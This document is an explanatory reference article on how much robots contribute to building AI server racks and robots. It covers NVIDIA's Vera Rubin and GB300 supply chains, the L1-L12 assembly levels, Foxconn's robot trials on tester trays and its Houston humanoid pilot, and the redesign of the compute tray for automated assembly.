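# Robots that build robots and data-centre hardware: how far machines contribute to their own manufacture

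## The production chain from ore to data hall, and how to measure the machines' share

Robots now place components on circuit boards, help assemble AI servers (the computers that train and run AI models), work in factories that make more robots, and help run chip factories. People still design these products, direct the factories, repair the equipment and supply the materials. How much machines contribute to their own manufacture therefore depends on which part of the production chain one measures and what one counts.

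An industrial robot is a programmable arm or similar machine, usually fixed in place, that repeats a task in a factory. A humanoid robot has a torso and two arms with hands or grippers, and stands on legs or a wheeled base. Factory automation also includes many machines that replace human work but are not usually called robots, such as conveyors, test ovens and chip-making tools.

### One rack, from ore to data hall

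The central product of the chain is the rack, a cabinet that holds an AI system's computing, networking and power units and runs as one machine. NVIDIA, the American company that designs the processors, calls its current model the Vera Rubin NVL72. According to NVIDIA's technical description of the platform, one such rack contains 1.3 million components, including nearly 1,300 chips, and weighs roughly 4,000 pounds (1,800 kilograms). Its 18 compute trays, which slide into the rack like drawers, hold 72 graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the AI calculation, and 36 general-purpose processors (CPUs). Nine more trays hold switches that pass data between the GPUs, and 5,000 copper cables at the back of the rack connect all 27 trays.

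The chain begins in mines and refineries. Hardware factories need high-purity materials: silicon for the chips, copper for cables and cooling plates, steel and aluminium for the cabinet, glass fibre and resin for the circuit boards, and many gases and chemicals. Accounts of server manufacture rarely go back that far. A film NVIDIA played at a trade-show keynote starts several stages later, with a blank silicon wafer at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer (its narration is transcribed in *NVIDIA at COMPUTEX 2025*, 2025).

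The film follows the Grace Blackwell rack, the generation before Vera Rubin. TSMC takes each wafer through hundreds of steps that build up the transistors layer by layer, then cuts it into separate chips, or dies, and picks out the good ones. TSMC and two packaging companies, SPIL and Amkor, attach 32 processor dies and 128 stacks of fast memory, which has its own chip-making chain, to a second wafer whose etched metal lines connect them. KYEC, a testing company, then stresses every packaged processor for several hours in ovens at 125 degrees Celsius. At Foxconn, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer (a company that builds hardware designed or sold by others), robots work day and night placing more than 10,000 components on the processor board. Four other companies supply copper cooling blocks, and a second Foxconn plant makes the network cards. These parts all go into the compute tray. Trays,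 switches and cable spines from many suppliers arrive at one place, where "skilled technicians" assemble the rack.

This is promotional material, but the division of labour in it is informative. The narration mentions robots once, at the circuit board, and workers once, at the rack. It is unclear whether people or machines fill the trays in between, which is the stage that most of the recent robot trials concern.

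NVIDIA (2026) put the Vera Rubin supply chain at hundreds of partners, 150 of them in Taiwan, with more than 350 factories in 30 countries. That count covers the whole platform, which includes five kinds of rack, so it is an upper limit for the NVL72. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, called this supply chain "twice as large as Grace Blackwell", as DataCentreNews UK reported. Some of the work has moved to the United States. TSMC made the first American Blackwell wafer in Phoenix, according to NVIDIA's *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence*, and the contract manufacturer Wistron has opened a 324,000-square-foot plant in Texas. According to NVIDIA's product page, the plant makes the previous generation's systems and will make Vera Rubin processor boards.

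A finished rack needs a building that can power and cool it. SiliconANGLE (2025) gave the Blackwell rack's power as 120 kilowatts. For Vera Rubin, Philpot (2026), in *NVIDIA Unveils the Vera Rubin NVL72*, lists about 190 to 230 kilowatts depending on the setting, though he works for a hardware seller and the figure is not NVIDIA's own. Liquid coolant removes all the heat. It enters the rack at up to 45 degrees Celsius from distribution units, which need pumps, pipes and outdoor coolers. At the 2025 keynote, Huang estimated that a one-gigawatt data centre would cost 60 to 80 billion dollars. On Philpot's figures, a gigawatt would power between 4,300 and 5,300 racks, or fewer after subtracting the power used for cooling.

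Some of the building work is also moving into factories. At its technology day in October 2026, Foxconn (2026) showed an NVIDIA reference design in which partners install racks in modular containers, complete the critical checks before shipment and connect the containers to a prepared site. Factories suit robots better than building sites do, so where a job is done affects how likely it is to be automated.

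Repair is the last stage of the chain and continues for as long as the hardware is in use. When one server in a rack fails, a technician can test that server alone, but tests of the whole rack or of the network between racks may disturb machines that are still working (see the glossary entry *manufacturing level*). NVIDIA has designed the Vera Rubin rack so that operators can remove a switch tray while the rest of the rack keeps running.

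### The industry's assembly levels

Server makers divide the middle of this chain into twelve levels, L1 to L12. The definitions below follow *Server Manufacturing Levels Defined*, a guide by the system builder AMAX. The right-hand column comes from Foxconn chairman Young Liu's account of the company's sites, reported by the Taiwanese news outlet udn in *鴻海董座劉揚偉：輝達VR平台高精密度的秘訣…AI機櫃周產達2千個* (2026).

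| Level | What leaves the line | Foxconn sites that Liu named |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Single parts, such as mouldings and unpainted metal | Taiwan, Vietnam |
| L2 | Small subassemblies | Taiwan, Vietnam |
| L3 | A chassis of metal and plastic | Taiwan, Vietnam |
| L4 | A kit of chassis, power supply, cables and backplane | Taiwan, Vietnam |
| L5 | A complete enclosure with working connections | Taiwan, Vietnam |
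| L6 | An enclosure with its motherboard, after a power-on test | Hsinchu, Taiwan |
| L7 | The same with add-on cards, such as GPUs and network cards | none named |
| L8 | The same with storage drives | none named |
| L9 | The same with CPUs and memory | none named |
| L10 | A complete server, tested and loaded with software | Taoyuan, Taiwan |
| L11 | A full rack of servers, cabled and tested as one system | United States, Mexico |
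| L12 | Several racks, networked and tested as a cluster | United States, Mexico |

Liu offered these places as examples, so Foxconn may do the same work elsewhere. The late stages of production are close to the buyers. Focus Taiwan's *Hon Hai's 2026 capex to focus on AI expansion* (2026) reported that Foxconn (formally Hon Hai) is enlarging its campuses in Texas, Wisconsin, Ohio and California to meet American clients' requirements, and that it is also spending capital on automation in Taiwan, the United States, Mexico and Vietnam. Liu also said that Foxconn can now build 2,000 racks a week, up from 1,000. What Foxconn automates matters for the whole industry because the company has, by its own account, about a 40 percent share of the world's AI servers, as reported in Observer's *Foxconn Chairman Young Liu Wants to Build Half the World's A.I. Servers* (2026).

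GIGABYTE's *Server Manufacturing Levels* notes that the scope of a level varies with the manufacturer and the product, especially in the middle levels. A Vera Rubin tray fits those levels poorly because its CPUs and GPUs arrive already mounted together on "superchip" boards, whereas in the older scheme GPU cards are added at L7 and CPUs at L9.

More important for the question of self-manufacture, the scale covers only part of the production chain. It leaves out refining, chip-making and memory, as well as the data-centre building, its power supply and later repairs. Liu's statement that Foxconn takes AI racks from level 1 to level 12 is a claim about assembly, and a company could automate all twelve levels while still buying every chip from another company.

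### The parts of a robot

The production chain for a robot is different, and most of its mechanical difficulty lies in the joints. A typical electric joint contains a motor, a reduction gear, bearings and a sensor that measures the joint's angle. The motor has copper windings and strong permanent magnets, which usually depend on rare-earth metals. The reduction gear turns the motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement, and the bearings hold the moving parts in line. The robot senses its surroundings with cameras and force sensors, and a controller, in effect a small computer, runs the motors. A mobile robot also needs a battery. Final assembly consists of fitting the joints to the limbs, running the cables, loading the software and calibrating the robot.

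A robot's gears and bearings come from precision-machining firms, its magnets from metallurgical plants and its batteries from chemical plants. A robot factory that buys its joints ready-made does only the final assembly. The robot's sensors and controller contain chips, so robots and server racks both depend on chip factories.

### What "built by robots" can mean

A press release can use the phrase "built by robots" for very different contributions to production. The phrase could refer to a wheeled robot that brings boxes of parts to a bench, a machine that solders components to a board, an arm that presses one connector into a tray, or a hypothetical line that turns bare parts into a tested rack with no one present.

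Even an accurate count of parts can mislead readers about the machines' share of the work. Each Vera Rubin compute tray holds two superchip boards with 17,000 components apiece, so a rack's 18 trays hold 612,000 components, or 47 percent of its 1.3 million. If machines place those components, as they did on the Blackwell board in NVIDIA's film, then robots position nearly half the parts of an AI rack, even if people do everything else from the tray onwards.

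A useful claim about a machine's contribution specifies which steps the machine performs and at what level, and includes some measure of how well it performs them.

Success rate is the share of attempts at a task that end correctly without a person stepping in. Even a high rate can leave a lot of human work, because failures add up over steps and over volume. Suppose a compute tray needs 20 robot steps, each with a 99 percent success rate, and failures are independent. The chance that a tray gets through all 20 steps without human help is 0.99^20, or about 82 percent. If all of Foxconn's 2,000 weekly racks were NVL72s, they would need 36,000 compute trays, and people would have to step in on roughly 6,500 of them every week. The success rate for one step therefore can't be used as the rate for the whole job, and a rate from a few dozen laboratory attempts is a poor guide to the rare failures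 that dominate in a factory.

Cycle time is the time a station takes to finish one unit. It depends heavily on where the clock starts and stops, as the published times for assembling a Vera Rubin compute tray show. NVIDIA's technical description gives five minutes, down from nearly two hours for the previous design. An NVIDIA post of July 2026 gives one minute, and Liu's figure in the udn report is 20 minutes. None of the three figures comes with a list of the steps it covers. Assembling 36,000 trays a week would require about 72 stations running around the clock at 20 minutes a tray, 18 at five minutes and four at one minute. A shorter time does not show that a robot did the work, since a simpler tray is also quicker for a person to assemble.

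Success rate and cycle time have to be read together. If a station needs 60 seconds per tray and fails once in 20 attempts, and a technician then spends ten minutes fixing the problem while the station waits, the average time per tray is 90 seconds. The technician is busy for a third of the station's working day, but an advertised cycle time of one minute would not include that work.

Lights-out production runs for a stated period with nobody on the factory floor. The period matters most, because a machining cell that works through the night from a stock of parts is lights-out for those eight hours even if a day shift loads the stock, clears jams and changes worn tools. The cell also still qualifies if staff monitor it from a control room, since they are not on the floor.

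### Closure, and why one factory can have several values

Unlike these measures, closure indicates whether machines could reproduce the factory itself. It is the share of what a production system needs to copy itself that the system can make or do, measured by mass, parts or labour. Components that the system cannot make are called imported parts.

A hypothetical workshop of machine tools and robots sets out to make a full copy of itself. It can cast and cut metal, but it buys its motors and electronics.

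| Group | Origin | Mass | Number of parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames, machine beds and housings | the workshop | 9,000 kg | 2,000 |
| Motors, bearings, screws and cables | imports | 950 kg | 12,000 |
| Chips and other electronics | imports | 50 kg | 6,000 |
| Whole copy | | 10,000 kg | 20,000 |

The workshop's closure is 90 percent by mass but 10 percent by number of parts, because it makes the few heavy parts and imports the many small ones. If the copy takes 2,000 hours of work on site, 1,200 by machines and 800 by people, the machines' share of the labour is 60 percent. If people at the suppliers spend another 6,000 hours on the imported parts, counting those hours lowers the share to 15 percent (1,200 of 8,000). The four figures describe the same workshop and differ only because of the unit and what counts as part of the system.

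Each unit suits a different purpose. Mass is most useful when imports have to be shipped a long way. Labour best indicates whether production could continue without people, provided that the count includes labour at suppliers. The number of parts gives a rough idea of how much of the variety a system can make, but it depends on what counts as a component. SiliconANGLE reported 600,000 components for the Blackwell rack in March 2025, and NVIDIA's keynote film gave a figure of 1.2 million two months later, probably because the two defined a component differently. A factory that made 300,000 of them would have a closure of 50 percent by the first count and 25 percent by the second.

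An average can also hide the lack of a part that the machine needs to work. The electronics in the example make up only half a percent of the mass, but the copy does not work without them. A closure figure for any self-copying machine, real or proposed, therefore needs to include its unit and a list of imported parts. The production loop can sustain itself without human labour only if machines can supply every part on that list.

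### Five jobs that people may keep

Closure suits whole systems. For a single factory or trial it is more practical to ask what people still do there. The cases that follow use a yardstick of five jobs, which is a device of this reference and not an industry standard:

- Performing steps, as the technicians do who assemble the rack in NVIDIA's film.
- Watching, on the floor or from a control room, for anything that goes wrong. Software can take over some of it: GIGABYTE sells a program that monitors the hardware of a whole cluster in real time.
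- Recovering from failures, for instance when someone frees a connector that a robot has pushed in crooked.
- Maintaining machines, which includes changing worn grippers, recalibrating cameras and repairing the robots themselves.
- Engineering and direction. Before anyone assembles a server, the rack-building process in Supermicro's *rack integration* guide starts with an analysis of the application, a power budget, a parts list and a layout, then a prototype. Somebody must also decide what to produce, program the robots and redesign the line when the product changes.

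Automation seldom removes these five jobs at the same rate. A robot that takes over every step at a bench creates new maintenance work and often a new job monitoring it. A line can run all night with no one on the floor and still depend on engineers who work elsewhere. Each case ends with a list of the jobs people still do.

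## Foxconn and NVIDIA's trials of robots on AI server assembly

Foxconn and NVIDIA have two projects that use robots in the steps between the finished circuit board and the finished rack, and press reports often treat them as one. In the first, robot arms fit a power bar and four cables into tester trays, which check GB300 systems before they ship. NVIDIA has released measured results for this work. In the second, Foxconn is bringing humanoid robots to its server plant in Houston, Texas, though almost everything public about that project is a plan or a demonstration.

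### How people build a GB300 rack

The GB300 NVL72 is the second version of the Grace Blackwell rack. It has the same layout as its successor, Vera Rubin, with 18 compute trays and nine switch trays, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026). Instrumental's *NVIDIA Case Study* describes each system as an "intricate, largely manual assembly" of more than 30 trays, a count that presumably includes the power units. Instrumental sells software for finding production faults, so it has a reason to stress the difficulty, but nothing NVIDIA has published contradicts the description.

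It is less clear how long the manual work takes. NVIDIA says one compute tray takes nearly two hours, against five minutes for the new design, but Taiwan News, reporting on a talk by Huang, gave the same times for a whole rack. The tray version is much more plausible, since five minutes for a rack would leave 11 seconds for each of its 27 trays. At two hours each, a rack's compute trays take 36 hours to assemble.

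### The busbar and the four cables

NVIDIA described the tester-tray trial in a blog post of early October 2026. ServerNews' *«Машины, которые делают машины»*, a Russian report that takes its title from the post ("Machines that make machines"), gives the most detailed account. Tester trays check that NVIDIA's computing systems work and perform as they should before customers receive them. NVIDIA needs few of them, and their design changes with every development cycle. A production line with fixed settings would therefore be obsolete before it paid for itself, so NVIDIA wanted robots that could cope with what it calls uncertainty.

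The arms have two jobs. One is to install the busbar, the metal bar that distributes power inside the tray. The robot has to grasp the bar, carry it to the tray, position it and screw it down at 16 points.

Each busbar has sixteen screws, so a robot can complete busbars reliably only if it very rarely fails on any one screw. If grasping and placing never fail and the screws fail independently, a robot that completes 95 percent of busbars fails on about three screws in every thousand. To reach NVIDIA's target of 99.5 percent, it can fail on only about three in ten thousand.

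The other job is to plug four cable connectors, two large (DC-SCI) and two small (MCIO), into sockets on the server board with very tight tolerances. Cables are awkward for robots because they bend. A screw hole is in nearly the same place on every tray, but a loose connector can hang at a different height and angle each time, and the cable pulls on it as the robot tries to line it up.

*Nvidia攜鴻海攻AI 機器人幫大忙 伺服器產線自動化首曝光*, a report in the Chinese-language American newspaper 世界新聞網, says that these two jobs were among the slowest and most complex in server assembly, and that earlier factory automation, which depended on fixed mechanical structures and clamps, could not do them without people. "Slowest" seems inconsistent with the two-hour baseline, because even at the robots' present speed both jobs together take about five minutes. Either the production tray involves much more work of this kind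 than the tester tray does, or most of the two hours is spent on steps outside the trial.

### Finding a connector and feeling it go in

Engineers from NVIDIA's robotics laboratory in Seattle and from its Isaac group, which makes robot software, developed the equipment with Foxconn. According to 世界新聞網, it includes adaptive 3D-printed fingers, precise force sensors and a purpose-built model for pose estimation.

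Adaptive fingers generally flex slightly, so they can fit around a part that is a little out of position. 3D printing suits small production runs because engineers can reshape the fingers quickly when a connector changes.

Pose estimation means working out an object's position and rotation, each described by three numbers, from camera images. This is hard in server trays because they are crowded and full of shiny metal, and the connectors are small. NVIDIA and Foxconn therefore built a pose model specifically for these parts.

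Even a good estimate is often not enough for the last few millimetres, where the robot has to rely on touch because its fingers and the connector can block the camera's view of the socket. NVIDIA's *R²D²*, a digest of the company's robotics research, calls tasks like this contact-rich manipulation, in which the robot repeatedly or continuously touches its surroundings and has to control force as well as motion.

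*Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026) describes a conventional way to combine the two senses. Its robot plugs a harness with six connectors into a test board designed by NIST, the American standards institute. Cameras guide the robot to each connector and then to its socket. During insertion, software reads the forces and torques at the robot's wrist and classifies the attempt as good or failed. After a failure, the robot moves the connector in a spiral, guided by the same sensors, until it finds the socket. To ensure that the robot can grip the connector, the paper defines a favourable starting position, in which the connector hangs within five centimetres of its socket and the cable is within 45 degrees of vertical. The paper concludes that robots can handle cables in demonstrations but in general remain "far from production ready" for such tasks.

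Robots have done better with other connectors. *MCFR* (2026) reports tests on board-to-board connectors, the small, flat kind found in smartphones. An attempt counted as a success if the connector was fully seated before the insertion force reached 25 newtons, a limit based on the force people need to insert them by hand. The new method was tried 50 times on each of eight connector types and succeeded in 99.25 percent of attempts, failing three times in 400. Two other methods succeeded in 22 and 94 percent of attempts on the same connectors. Phone connectors aren't pulled by a thick server cable, so the result is weak evidence about DC-SCI plugs, but it does show that robots can insert small electronic connectors with success rates close to what a factory needs.

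### Teaching an arm to assemble a tray

Press accounts of the tester-tray trial do not describe how the arms learned to use touch. NVIDIA has published one method for closely related work. In *PAKT*, Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) trained a robot arm on four insertion and assembly tasks, including one involving a data-centre compute tray and another fitting memory modules. According to the paper, industry requires micrometre precision, success rates above 99 percent and the speed of a human worker.

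Their robot learns by trial and error on the real hardware, with a person beside it:

1. The operator takes hold of the arm and pushes it through the task a few times. These demonstrations go into a store of examples.
2. The robot tries the task itself. Ten times a second, a neural network takes in images from two wrist cameras along with the gripper's position and speed, and chooses the next small movement.
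3. A second network judges from the same observations whether the attempt has succeeded. If it gives a score above 0.85, the robot receives a reward of 1, and otherwise 0.
4. When the robot does something unsafe or clumsy, the operator holds down a button, which pauses the network, and steers the arm by hand. The correction joins the stored examples. Training draws equally on human examples and on the robot's own attempts.

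Guiding an arm by hand has a known drawback. People can easily push it along a path that is too fast or too jerky for the robot to repeat, and then the example is useless. PAKT deals with this by measuring the operator's push and calculating how a simulated object would respond to it:

acceleration = (force of the push − damping × velocity) ÷ virtual mass

The arm follows the simulated object under the same speed and acceleration limits that apply when it works alone, so the robot can reproduce every demonstrated movement.

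A separate controller, running a thousand times a second, then turns each intended movement into forces at the joints. Leaving out the terms that compensate for the arm's own weight and inertia, it behaves like a spring with a shock absorber:

force = stiffness × position error + damping × velocity error

This is important for plugs. If a connector catches on the rim of its socket, the arm falls behind its intended position and the force builds gradually. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, for example, an arm held back by two millimetres presses with two newtons. A robot programmed to reach its position regardless of resistance would push as hard as its motors allowed and could bend the pins.

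The whole system cut the time per task by 23 to 48 percent and the number of human corrections by 62 to 86 percent compared with an earlier method, in which the operator corrected the robot with a kind of 3D mouse. Most of the gain in speed came from the controller. When both methods used the same controller, guidance by hand still reduced corrections by 34 to 64 percent, but final success and speed were about the same. The evidence is limited because all the measurements come from one trained operator, and only the memory-module task was repeated, with five runs. The method reduces the human work of teaching, but still needs an attentive person throughout training.

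### How the tester-tray results compare with the targets

ServerNews gives both the measured results and NVIDIA's targets:

| Task | Measured | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Busbar, success rate | above 95% | 99.5% |
| Busbar, time | 160 seconds | 124 seconds |
| Connectors, success rate | 90–95% | none reported |
| Connectors, time | about 40 seconds per cable | 72 seconds for all four |

The busbar station misses its targets for both success rate and speed. Raising the success rate from 95 to 99.5 percent means cutting failures from as many as one in 20 to one in 200, and the station must also work almost a quarter faster. These aims conflict because an obvious way to raise the success rate is to let the robot retry, which takes time.

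Cable insertion is further behind on speed. At 40 seconds each, plugging in four cables one after another takes 160 seconds. Two arms working in parallel without waiting for each other would still need 80 seconds. ServerNews lists coordinating the arms during this step among the unsolved problems, so 80 seconds is optimistic for now.

It is unclear whether the 90 to 95 percent rate applies to each connector or to the complete job of seating all four. The Taiwanese reports give it for "multi-connector insertion", which could mean the complete job. ServerNews gives it alongside a time per cable, which suggests a rate per connector. If the rate is per connector and failures are independent, the robot would seat all four without help on only 66 to 81 percent of trays, and would complete both the connectors and the busbar without help on 62 to 77 percent. If the rate already covers all four connectors,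 the robot would complete both jobs without help on 86 to 90 percent of trays.

The per-connector reading seems slightly more likely, but the failures are probably not independent. Glare or a badly positioned tray could spoil several insertions at once, and when failures cluster this way, more trays have none. The safest estimate is that between one in ten and nearly four in ten trays would need a person's help.

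The press accounts don't include the number of attempts the percentages are based on. That number would matter even if NVIDIA had reported reaching its target, because a team would need about 600 attempts in a row without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that a station succeeds more than 99.5 percent of the time. For trays built in small numbers, that could take a long time.

Production racks require still higher reliability. If each of the 18 compute trays in a GB300 rack needed one busbar like the tester tray's, a station with a 95 percent success rate would install all 18 without help in only 40 percent of racks. With a 99.5 percent success rate, it would do so in 91 percent of racks.

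### Whether the robots are already in production

Accounts of the same blog post disagree about how far the work has progressed. Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia, Hon Hai use robots to improve GB300 assembly success rates* (2026) credits the two companies with that improvement. 世界新聞網 goes further, saying robots have greatly increased production yield, the share of units made without defects. But ServerNews reports that the technology is not yet ready for mass use.

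ServerNews's account is the most convincing of the three on this point. It fits the measured results, which fall short of the targets wherever the report gives both, and it identifies a specific obstacle, coordinating the arms. Unnamed people in the industry claim that the GB300's many cables used to hurt yield and that robots have helped, but they give no figure. The robots in the trial build tester trays, and assembling test equipment better does not directly reduce defects in the trays that customers buy. Focus Taiwan's wording can also be true if "improved" means better than the robots' earlier attempts. No report gives a success rate for skilled workers doing the same two jobs, so there is no basis for saying that the robots do them more reliably than people.

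A documented gain in yield on GB300 assembly at Foxconn comes from software. According to NVIDIA, the company DeepHow is developing a system that tracks assembly movements on the GB300's processor boards and checks them against the standard procedure. NVIDIA credits the system with helping to raise first-pass yield, the share of boards that pass without rework, by 3 percent. The example also suggests that people still do much of the board assembly by hand, since there would be little need to check each movement against the procedure if robots did the work.

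Two of the Taiwanese-sourced reports are also confusing because they go straight on to the "100 percent automated" production line for the new Vera Rubin rack. That claim is about a different product, whose tray NVIDIA redesigned to make it easier to assemble.

Two news reports also gave incomplete time figures. *輝達分享與鴻海最新自動化成果 機器人組裝GB300成功率突破95%*, from the news site udn (聯合新聞網), gives the success rates as results and lists 124 and 72 seconds as targets, but omits the slower times that the robots achieved. IT之家's *英伟达与鸿海展示自动化成果，机器人组装 GB300 的母线成功率超 95%* does the same. A hurried reader of either would conclude that the robots are already that fast.

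Both reports add that the overall cycle time is at most twice that of a skilled worker, but their Chinese phrasing could describe either a result or a target. 世界新聞網 presents it as a result. It is more likely to be a target, because it comes directly after two other targets in the list and ServerNews, which gives measured times, doesn't include it among the results. If it is a target and refers to the 196 seconds that the two time targets add up to, a skilled worker needs about 98 seconds for both jobs. The robots take 320 seconds when they do the cables one by one, which is more than three times as long. If it is a result, the worker needs at least 160 seconds. Under either reading, NVIDIA is prepared to accept a robot that is slower than a person, which can make sense if the robot also runs at night.

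### The humanoids in Houston

The Houston project is older and has produced less data. In June 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia products could be made using humanoid robots for the first time* relayed a Reuters report that the two companies were in talks about using humanoids at the plant. The robots would start work in the first quarter of 2026, when GB300 production there was due to begin. Foxconn had reportedly trained robots to pick up and put down objects, insert cables and do assembly work. The type and number of robots had not been decided. Foxconn was also expected to present two models later that year, one with legs and one on a wheeled base.

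Foxconn confirmed the plan in October 2025, saying that the Houston factory would be among the first to deploy humanoid robots running NVIDIA's Isaac GR00T N on production lines, Lee reported for Reuters. GR00T N is a general-purpose robot model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Engineers can train one model for several tasks instead of programming each task separately.

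At NVIDIA's GTC conference in March 2026, Foxconn showed details of its industrial humanoid in the United States for the first time. 聯合新聞網's *鴻海於 GTC 首次公開與 NVIDIA 合作開發的 AI 工業機器人細節* lists three tasks: picking and placing parts, driving screws and moving materials. The robot learns partly in simulation and partly through repeated trials in real factories. Besides GR00T, it uses FoundationPose, an NVIDIA model for pose estimation, and a Jetson Thor computer. The list omits cable insertion, one of the skills reported the year before. The omission may only reflect what suits a trade-show booth, but cable insertion is also the skill that gives the tester-tray arms the most trouble.

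By June 2026, NVIDIA was saying that wheeled humanoids were operating in Foxconn's factories, but it did not say which factories. It listed the assembly tasks its software supports as picking and placing, two-armed work, and screwdriving with force control. Part of that software, Isaac Teleop, lets people control robots remotely, typically to record demonstrations for training.

The reported plans were for fewer than ten robots in April 2026 and more than ten in Texas by 30 October, which is the scale of a pilot. According to ServerNews, Foxconn expects to extend the use of such robots to other sites in Texas and to Wisconsin and California. Even if all of this happens on schedule, a dozen robots is very few for a company that says it can build 2,000 racks a week.

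The announcements omit the humanoids' success rate and cycle time, which steps they perform on which tray, and how often a person takes over, so readers cannot judge from them how much the robots contribute.

It is also unclear what Foxconn gains from the humanoid form in Houston. Tom's Hardware reported that Houston was attractive because it is newer and has more space than Foxconn's existing plants. That should also make ordinary robot arms easier to install, and it weakens the usual argument for humanoids, which is that they fit into workplaces built for people. Unlike an arm bolted to the floor, a wheeled humanoid can move between stations as demand changes, but it has to locate itself again at each stop, and any error in its position adds to the error in placing a screw or a plug. If fixed arms with purpose-made fingers seat connectors 90 to 95 percent of the time, a mobile robot with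 general-purpose hands is unlikely to do better at this stage.

### Jobs that people keep

- Performing steps. On the tester tray, people do everything except the busbar and the four cables, and they still carry out most of the assembly of GB300 production trays. Which steps the Houston humanoids have taken over is not public.
- Watching. Force sensors and trained classifiers can tell whether a plug has gone in, so some of this work is moving to machines. During training, an operator has to watch every attempt.
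- Recovering from failures. Someone has to reseat the connector or remove the crooked screw on the 10 to 38 trays in every hundred that the reported rates imply, assuming that failures are independent.
- Maintaining machines. None of the accounts describes this work, though both projects presumably add some that a manual bench doesn't need.
- Engineering and direction. Specialists at NVIDIA and Foxconn designed the fingers, built the pose model and set the targets, and people have to teach the robots each new task. Tester trays change often, so this work keeps coming back, although AI agents have begun to write training code for a related task, the installation of graphics cards.

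## The Vera Rubin server tray, redesigned so that robots can assemble it

In the GB300 trial, engineers tried to make robots capable of assembling a tray full of cables and screws. For Vera Rubin, NVIDIA changed the tray instead. Manufacturers call this design for assembly. The usual rules are to use fewer parts, avoid anything that bends, and shape each part so that it can go in only one way, preferably in a straight line. Journalists have seen the simpler tray, but the claim that robots now assemble it without human help comes from NVIDIA.

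### Why the older tray was hard to assemble

Fast Company's *Where Nvidia is going, it doesn’t need cables*, an account of a visit to an NVIDIA laboratory, reports that the GB200 and GB300 trays each contain 50 or 60 cables. The cables add 100 to 120 assembly steps, presumably one for each end. They also block access to other parts, both in the factory and during later repairs. Andrew Bell, NVIDIA's senior vice-president of hardware engineering, said in the article that a tray took two to three hours to assemble and that workers initially had about a 20 percent chance of getting it right on the first try.

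Even careful workers can have a success rate that low. If all errors come from 110 cable connections and are independent, workers who get 20 percent of trays right get about 98.5 percent of connections right, since 0.2^(1/110) is about 0.985. They make roughly one mistake in 70 connections.

Workers improved with practice, but NVIDIA ships parts to contractors and partners such as Dell instead of mass-producing trays itself, and each new team had to learn the cabling from the beginning. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, also call cables the major point of failure in GB200 and GB300 assembly. Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers* that NVIDIA blames cables and hoses for production problems that delayed the product.

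Robots would have been slow at connecting the cables. At the 40 seconds per cable measured in the GB300 trial, a single arm would take more than an hour to make 100 connections.

### How the new tray fits together

The redesign began with the cooling. Older racks cool some parts with liquid and others with air, and the fans fill a large section in the middle of each tray. Vera Rubin trays use only liquid cooling, so NVIDIA could replace the fans with a midplane, a circuit board that stands upright across the tray and has connectors on both faces. Fast Company explains that the midplane would have obstructed the airflow in an air-cooled tray.

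The boards on either side plug straight into the midplane, which carries the data signals that used to run through cables. Chu and colleagues list six kinds of module:

| Module | Number per tray | What it holds | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strata | 2 | Two GPUs, one CPU and the CPU's memory | Back |
| Midplane | 1 | Connectors on both faces | Middle |
| Orchid | 4 | Two network cards, two sockets for network transceivers, one slot for a drive | Front left and right, stacked in pairs |
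| BlueField-4 | 1 | A processor that handles network traffic | Front centre |
| Power delivery | 1 | Power circuits | In front of the midplane |
| System management | 1 | Monitoring and control electronics | In front of the midplane |

The tray still has two cables, one for power and one for networking, although NVIDIA describes it as having none. It has no hoses. It connects to the coolant supply automatically when someone slides it into the rack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab*. The reporter also saw a retention arm, a lever that holds a Strata board in place and lets it slide in or out within seconds.

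The redesign removes most of what made the GB300 tray difficult for a robot to assemble. A rigid board keeps its shape between the gripper and the socket, and it travels in a straight line. The robot still has to control how hard it pushes, but it no longer has to find a loose plug and turn it the right way round.

Fewer steps also explain most of the improvement in quality that Bell claims. He put the chance of a correct first assembly at 95 percent, even in a factory that has never built the tray, and expected 98 or 99 percent after a month. If fitting ten modules and two cables takes 12 steps, each still done correctly 98.5 percent of the time, about 84 percent of trays would be right the first time. Reaching 95 percent requires a rate of about 99.6 percent per step, so each connection must also have become more reliable.

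Bell's comparison slightly overstates the new tray's advantage, because the 20 percent figure dates from the start of production and he gave no rate for experienced teams. He also didn't say whether people or robots achieve the 95 percent, or which tests a tray has to pass to count as correct.

### Twenty minutes, five minutes or one

Published assembly times differ by a factor of 20. NVIDIA gave the one-minute figure in its July post. *輝達Vera Rubin NVL72量產機櫃亮相 鴻海組裝、出貨微軟100%自動生產*, a report on the first production rack by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gave the same figure in late August.

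| Who made the claim | Reported by | Older tray | New tray | Who assembles the new tray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, January 2026 | Chu and colleagues | 2 hours | 5 minutes | Not stated |
| NVIDIA, at a press event | Tom's Hardware | About 2.5 hours, by a person | Within 5 minutes | Robots |
| Andrew Bell | Fast Company | 2 to 3 hours | 5 minutes | Not stated |
| NVIDIA, July 2026 | NVIDIA | "Hours" | 1 minute | Not stated |
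| NVIDIA, August 2026 | 聯合新聞網 | Not stated | One tray every minute | Robot arms |
| Young Liu, 30 October 2026 | udn | 2 hours | 20 minutes | Not stated |

These figures probably don't all measure the same thing. A line that finishes one tray every minute need not assemble each tray in one minute, just as a car factory can finish a car every minute although each car spends many hours on the line. The relationship is simple:

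trays on the line = trays finished per minute × minutes each tray spends there

A line can finish one tray every minute if each tray takes five minutes and five are in progress, or if each takes 20 minutes and 20 are in progress. All three figures could therefore be true of the same line. The August wording, one tray completed every minute, fits this explanation better than the July post, which says that the redesign cut the assembly time itself to one minute.

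The gap between five and 20 minutes is harder to explain. Liu may have included inspection, or NVIDIA may have timed an ideal assembly and Foxconn a real one. Liu's figure of 20 minutes is safer for estimating factory work, since he speaks for the company that builds the trays and had no reason to make assembly look slow.

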